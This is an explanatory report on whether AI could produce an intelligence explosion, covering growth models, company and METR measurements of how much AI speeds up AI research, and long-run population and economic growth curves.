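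Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour can replace computing power at AI companies. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of the formula to it. The sample is small, and nearly all the labour in those years was human.

Much also depends on what counts as computing power. The ratio of researchers to total computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the years. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and neither has. This is good evidence against a very negative ρ, but it is weaker if the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grow along with a company's computing power, so the number of such experiments it can run may hardly change. Which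 version of the formula applies therefore depends on the unresolved question, raised by Chan and colleagues, of whether experiments must grow in step with the largest models.

### Whether millions of researchers can work at once

Jones's equation also assumes that a large enough research staff can make progress arbitrarily fast, an assumption that plentiful computing power would not remove. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a project to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers join the project, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

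Trammell proposes that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. In AI research, every training run includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. This should be easier for machines than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records. He therefore expects a large but limited increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

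The outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely.

As a result, a historical estimate of returns above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1 would still rule one out. Trammell nonetheless thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He also mentions ways to speed up research that do not depend on adding researchers, such as better judgement about which experiments to run.

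### Solomonoff's four years

Better software may also shorten the time that each improvement takes. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case, which Ord retells. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI took over the work that keeps this trend going, each doubling would double the speed of the AI researchers and halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

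In this example, the tenth doubling would take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too little time to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. The example also leaves out the increasing labour and capital that faster chips have required.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the waiting times can add up to a finite total even if speed does not double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total grows without limit, reaching about 15 years after a thousand generations and about 29 after a million.

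### Ord's theorem on generation time

Feedback in Solomonoff's example comes in discrete steps. The power-law equation hides this because an equation in dA/dt treats feedback as continuous, as if each tiny gain in capability instantly helped to produce the next. In reality, an AI system helps to design a successor, which the developer must train and test before it can contribute. Ord calls the duration of one such cycle the generation time.

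If the generation time is fixed, singular growth cannot occur, however strong the feedback, because only finitely many cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, a process that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current level in each cycle reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over its first five cycles. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in the time of a single cycle, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

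The same argument applies if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum. For singular growth it has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Ord's theorem states the exact condition. Write T_n for the duration of the *n*th cycle and ΔA_n for the capability added in it. Then growth is singular if and only if

Σ T_n converges, and Σ ΔA_n diverges to +∞

A singularity requires both that the durations of infinitely many cycles add up to a finite time and that their gains add up to more than any finite amount. Ord names the requirement on durations after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time.

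Two examples show how sharp the division is. In one, the *n*th cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time is infinite, so growth is not singular. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A, but growth is singular.

But the singular process is much less alarming than the non-singular one. If both start at 1, the non-singular process reaches 2,048 within two years and a number with more than 600 digits in the next cycle. The singular process takes almost ten years to gain 10, and its asymptote is about a century away. Whether growth is singular therefore does not determine whether it is fast enough to be dangerous.

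Growth can therefore be faster than exponential and still have no asymptote. A few continuous equations also behave this way. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, A grows with an exponent that itself grows exponentially, yet A is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Among continuous equations, such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth, but Ord argues that they become the default once the model includes a generation time.

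### Phases that end in a plateau

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can already redesign the software around itself in seconds, but this improves only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

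He sketches a scenario in which two limits take effect in turn. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once automation is complete and cycles cannot shrink further, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

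To illustrate how much the minimum generation time matters with invented numbers, suppose the first cycle takes a year, each later one is 10 per cent shorter, and each raises A by 10 per cent. Without a minimum, A reaches infinity after exactly ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the shortening stops after 24 cycles, a little over nine years in. At the end of year ten, A is about 23 times its starting level, and it then roughly triples every year.

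The plateau could be far below the limits of intelligence. An explosion might stop earlier because silicon chips or neural networks had reached their limits, because training data lacked some kinds of knowledge, or because the system that started it had weaknesses. Forecasts of a perfectly rational or all-knowing AI depend on none of these stopping it first.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar speed limit in an independent model. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of feedback processes such as epidemics. In his model, it is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles. Adding researchers or computers speeds up progress but cannot make improvements grow arbitrarily fast. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle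 takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months.

Burtsev's reproduction number eventually falls below 1 if research gets hard enough, so a period of self-amplification can end on its own. The number can also exceed 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it, and an assessment of any one company would then miss the acceleration. For example, if two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains 0.5 from the other's advances through published research or shared tools, the combined figure is 1.1.

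### Measurements that can mislead

A score can go to infinity while the ability it measures stays finite. Ord's example is the average time a machine works between failures. If a machine improves from failing once in a hundred tasks to never failing, this average rises from a hundred tasks to infinity, but its reliability rises only from 99 to 100 per cent.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a somewhat similar measure that is widely used. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in the test perfectly, at any length. It might still be bad at learning from few examples or at original work, which the test does not cover. Similarly, even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at tasks whose results no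 program can check, since much recent progress has relied on training with automatic checks.

Rising growth rates do not show that growth is singular either. They imply an asymptote in the power-law equation, but not in general. Suppose the continuously compounded growth rate of some measure of AI rises steadily from zero, reaching 10 per cent a month after one month, 20 per cent after two and 30 per cent after three. The measure then grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After two years it is about three trillion times its starting level, but it never becomes infinite.

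Growth can also be faster than exponential on one scale but exponential or slower on the logarithm of that scale, just as chess progress looks linear in Elo ratings. Whether growth is singular does not depend on this choice of scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level in finite time, so does its logarithm. This makes singular growth the more objective property, but a finite stretch of data cannot confirm it. The conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole future of the process, and slow growth now can give way to much faster growth later. Ord accepts measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it.

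Burtsev reaches the related conclusion that money, computers and talented staff can produce rapid progress even when the reproduction number is below 1. A system whose number is just above 1 may amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. He therefore recommends estimating the strength of feedback over successive development cycles. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

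### What the equations leave open

Models can show that growth is singular if λ exceeds β, AI labour can substitute for computing power, more and more researchers can work at once, and generation times can keep falling fast enough.

Whether the conditions hold is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues have derived a threshold much like Burtsev's and tried to quantify it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Because the models behave very differently on either side of their thresholds, even a careful measurement close to a threshold would leave the outcome uncertain.

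The equations also do not describe society. A is usually the efficiency of software, and dA/dt = k × A^r does not determine whether factories, laws or medicine change with it, or whether people stay in control of the machines. A date on which A becomes infinite is therefore not a forecast of a break in human affairs, let alone extinction. Progress could also be dangerous without such a date. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same dangers.

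## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI systems can take over much of the work of AI research without making AI progress faster. They may do tasks that weren't slowing research down, or write code faster than people can review it. AI companies have published many figures on how much of the work AI does, but far fewer on the pace of progress, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

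### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, a stronger claim.

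Their test follows an improvement around a loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1:

(effort → software) × (capability → effort) × (software → capability) > 1

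The link from research effort to software efficiency is an elasticity, the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study of language models found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. Staff numbers and the stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the elasticity is about 1.

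To estimate how software progress affects capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among past models, those trained with ten times as much compute scored about 15 points higher. They assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency would have the same effect. On their capability scale, this gives an elasticity of 6.5.

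They have almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research effort, so they calculate how strong that link would need to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so one more ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive to meet the condition.

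Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9 per cent gain in productivity per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

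With that figure, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56, so the loop fails the test. Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort permanently by 1 per cent, which eventually makes its software 1 per cent more efficient. The more capable AI then adds 0.56 per cent to research effort, which eventually makes the software another 0.56 per cent more efficient. The next gains are 0.32 per cent and 0.18 per cent, and they keep shrinking. All the gains add up to about 2.3 per cent, so feedback still more than doubles the effect of the new staff. At 15 per cent a point, each gain would be as large as the one before, so the gains would continue indefinitely.

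### How firm the estimate is

The threshold moves a great deal with the assumed pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that pace. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, they imply these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
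| 10 times | 7% |

The two lower estimates cover pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the two higher ones cover all the software involved. If the highest estimate is right, a return of 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

But 9 per cent is probably too high, because it is based on the fourfold gain that staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. That gain also applies to people's own tasks, and human labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point, below every threshold in the table.

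On the other hand, the average may understate the recent return. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

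Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than software efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher. Outsiders cannot correct the calculation for this because no company publishes what it spends on running models for research.

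Passing the test once would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI may improve some parts of the software much faster than others. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already use half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double their efficiency. Progress would then speed up briefly, until the remaining parts became the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, well before it accelerates on work that matters to the wider economy.

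Much of the missing information is in company records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024, without which outsiders cannot measure recent software progress. They also ask how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Existing data on whether researchers can substitute for computing power are inconclusive. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both would be a cheap way to improve on these data.

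### What the developers count

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

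Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories of varying detail. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The index therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

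Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. If all the tasks took equally long, Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks could raise that figure, and time spent waiting for experiments or human decisions could lower it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produce is high-level planning.

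By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

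Some of OpenAI's evidence is closer to a measure of time saved. Agents are good at fixing faults in the company's research systems. Fewer people now attend the sessions where staff help with such faults, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers are also running more experiments each, although OpenAI notes that it has far more computing power than in 2025. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

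Anthropic has already run into such a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code and that human review of that code has become the constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An eightfold rise in code would mean an eightfold rise in progress only if the extra lines were as useful as the old ones and nothing else held the research up.

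A later Anthropic study of its own workforce found that by August, agents working under employees' direction were running for six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI made up 22 per cent of these sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Astera's *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%* adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. Anthropic warns against equating agents' running time with useful human work.

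### Whether people can judge their own speed

Staff surveys address speed more directly, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial that Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

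The trial involved few people, and the AI models it tested are now well over a year old. Its participants were also experts working on familiar code, who need help least. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helps researchers in late 2026. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured is more relevant, because later surveys rely on the same kind of self-assessment without a control group.

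In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of the company's staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

By October, staff were reporting far larger figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was twice the figure they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled between the two models, the loop would pass the 15 per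 cent test unless the newer model scored more than about 4.5 ECI points higher. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees had put little effort into their answers, and that a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Tests of research skill don't rely on self-assessment, but their results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where the aim is to maximise a measurable score. The same models often fail at complex debugging. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. These results show that AI can do parts of the job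 well, but the effect on a company's progress depends on how much those parts were slowing it down.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) argued that the clearest signal of an acceleration would be an upward curve in benchmark results. Epoch AI believed that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which then combined 37 benchmarks, had been rising faster since early 2024. Claude Code appeared a year later, so AI agents are unlikely to have caused that change. A faster trend is therefore not enough to show that AI is accelerating its own development. Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

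The time horizons that METR measures have also lengthened quickly, doubling roughly every four months according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But the measure became unreliable just when a change of pace would have been most interesting. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the longest time METR can measure without new tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the results cannot show how much longer the tasks would need to be for it to usually fail.

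The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

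METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

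Company estimates had been lower than METR's. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model in September, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October.

These unreleased models help show whether the recent rise in scores reflects permanently faster progress or a single advance that lifted scores once, after which they kept climbing at the old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but thinks the internal models rule it out. The internal models do make a one-time jump much less likely, but they cover only a few months, and several good models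 in a row could still be a temporary speedup. Evidence of a sustained doubling would require the faster rate to continue through further generations of models.

The estimate also depends on the measuring scale. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, scores from this version cannot be directly compared with public ECI scores because little data links the two sets. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

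METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it favours tasks with results that are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed progress up further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

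Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a separate analysis from Anthropic in the coming weeks.

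### What a doubling would mean

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this figure was. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other factors for 0.18. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

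Feedback too weak to sustain itself could produce a doubling of this kind. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if the product of the elasticities is ½, each round of feedback is half the size of the last, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so progress settles at twice the speed it would have without feedback. Progress would still slow down if companies stopped adding staff and computing power, but Anthropic has kept adding both. The process may not have settled yet, in which case the present speed-up understates the strength of the feedback. METR's result therefore makes a substantial feedback loop more likely but doesn't show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

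People are also still essential to the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing power remains scarce too. Security restrictions cut the use of its chips for work on its most advanced models by 59 per cent in one week, and other training work took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had many experiments waiting for chips. Adding more AI researchers would help less when chips are scarce.

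Another year of benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models from several companies, would show whether the pace has really doubled. Scores should keep rising about twice as fast as before October 2025 if it has, or return to their old rate of growth if the recent rise was a single jump. Growth that kept getting faster would be stronger evidence of an intelligence explosion, but if staff and computing power were also increasing, it would not prove that the acceleration could sustain itself.

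Settling that question requires measuring how much each gain in capability adds to research, and Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to do this. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal staff and computing power, and compare how much each group improved the efficiency of real training runs. Dividing the difference by the gap in the models' ECI scores would give a figure to compare with the 15 per cent threshold, once the company had corrected that threshold using its own spending and software records. The trial would need many teams to detect an effect of this size between two models only a point apart, and it would have to run long enough for the teams' ideas to be used in a large model.

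## What long-run growth records show about past and future breaks

Measurements of AI research cover only a few years, but estimates of the world's population and economic output go back many thousands of years. In these estimates, growth accelerated greatly at least twice, after the invention of farming and with the rise of industry. Several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates and extended the curves into the future, and some reach infinity this century.

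The best-known is Heinz von Foerster's curve, which appeared in *Science* in 1960. He and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Von Foerster's fit to human population growth has a singularity late in 2026, when the number of people becomes infinite, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of Friday, 13 November 2026 was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in an infinite population.

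He and his colleagues explained the shape of the curve by people's ability to cooperate. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food and space. But people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. With an exponent so close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate.

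| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The real population was above the formula's prediction for more than thirty years. Umpleby's list of literature on the equation includes a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year, so the feedback behind the curve had stopped working more than two decades before the population fell below it.

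### Why population growth sped up and then slowed

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, accounted for both the long acceleration and its end. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to the population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones, because population grows until income per head returns to a fixed level. If A is technology, p is population, g is each person's research productivity and α measures how much output depends on labour as opposed to land, the model is:

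growth rate of A = g × p

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) ÷ (1 − α) = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The yearly growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. If that relationship had continued after 1990, the population would have reached infinity in about 2026, very close to von Foerster's date.

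Population growth did not keep accelerating, because rich people have fewer children. When incomes are low, a rise in income lets more children survive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable, women can earn more, and families spend more on each child's education. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise, and eventually the birth rate falls. Kremer therefore expected prosperity to slow population growth, even without famine or environmental collapse.

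He found further support in what happened to populations separated by rising seas. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were cut off from one another. By 1500, their technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, and so presumably as their starting populations. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. The four regions still inhabited would fall into that order by chance 1 time in 24. The match is suggestive, but larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the ranking too.

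Yakovenko, a physicist, doubts that one curve describes the whole of history. He refitted the population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, then a mild acceleration, and von Foerster's pattern only from about 1700 to 2000. The curve fitted to those three centuries reaches infinity in 2030. The population has been below that curve since 2000, so he replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That forecast looks weak because his formula makes the decline mirror the rise and leaves out birth rates and ages. Also, at recent growth of about 70 million a year, the population would have passed his maximum by early 2026.

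### Separate growth modes or one long acceleration

Economic output is a better guide than population to recent history, since in the last century or two most of the gains have gone into higher incomes. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output covering two million years. He described them as a succession of exponential modes, each with its own fixed doubling time:

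| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by either factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one illustration by Hanson, such a mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

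Hanson's dates for the next mode are much less precise. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did before giving way, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which he treats as an even earlier mode, gives 2072. Counting the growth of each mode differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In another version of his abstract, he writes only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode in which output doubles in days.

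World output has grown more slowly since 2000 than the fitted curve implies. The curve implies growth of 5 per cent a year or more throughout the first two decades of this century, as industry in his sense took over. Output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. An estimated doubling time of weeks has the same error, because it is calculated by dividing the 6.3 years.

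Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled the record as one process with luck in it. He used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and assumed that

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is output, s sets the pace and δ covers steady losses or gains from outside. The exponent B shows how strongly the size of the economy speeds up its own growth. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46 per cent. Any value above zero tends to produce singular growth.

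With these numbers he simulated thousands of alternative histories. Half of those starting from 2019 reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Within the model, the probability of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, which assumes that the equation will continue to hold. Chance made a large difference in the simulations that began in 10,000 BC. One of twenty reached infinity by 3000 BC, and others had still not done so by AD 5000.

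Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and checking what came next. In a less technical account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, he reports that output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the histories simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, while all four observations since 1990 have been surprisingly low. Random shocks would not cluster in this way, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break that the model's smooth curve cannot account for. The recent misses are also growing more serious. Roodman's projection to 2047 implies that the world economy should be growing by about 8.5 per cent a year in 2026, nearly three times the usual rate of recent years.

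### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

There are no direct records of world population or output for dates as early as 5000 BC. Population estimates from about 200 BC onward draw on Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates, scholars rely on archaeology and on how many people a given way of life could feed. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but Roodman points out that scholars copied and adjusted one another's numbers, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. He adopts margins of error of 100 per cent for 10,000 BC, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

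The earliest population estimates are the least reliable. Hanson rejected a set from 1960 as "forty year old speculations" and used newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind that estimate and found that the stated area and density give 9.65 million. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, the anthropologist responsible for the figure, who was quick to assume that his own paper contained a mistake.

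Estimates of ancient output require guesses about income as well as population. Roodman multiplies population by an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BC, and before 1500 he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption produces a fall in average income between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer. It also makes the output series largely repeat the population series for most of the record, so the output series does not independently confirm Kremer's result.

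Kremer argues that even a very large percentage error in an ancient growth rate is tiny in absolute terms. Population grew by less than a thousandth of one per cent a year before 10,000 BC, and no plausible correction would bring that near the 2 per cent of the 1960s. This argument supports the claim that growth has sped up well, but it gives less support to any particular curve, because the choice between steady acceleration and separate modes depends on exactly when growth changed. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* likewise treats the much faster growth of the last two centuries as beyond dispute, and leaves open whether a continuous process or a new mode produced it.

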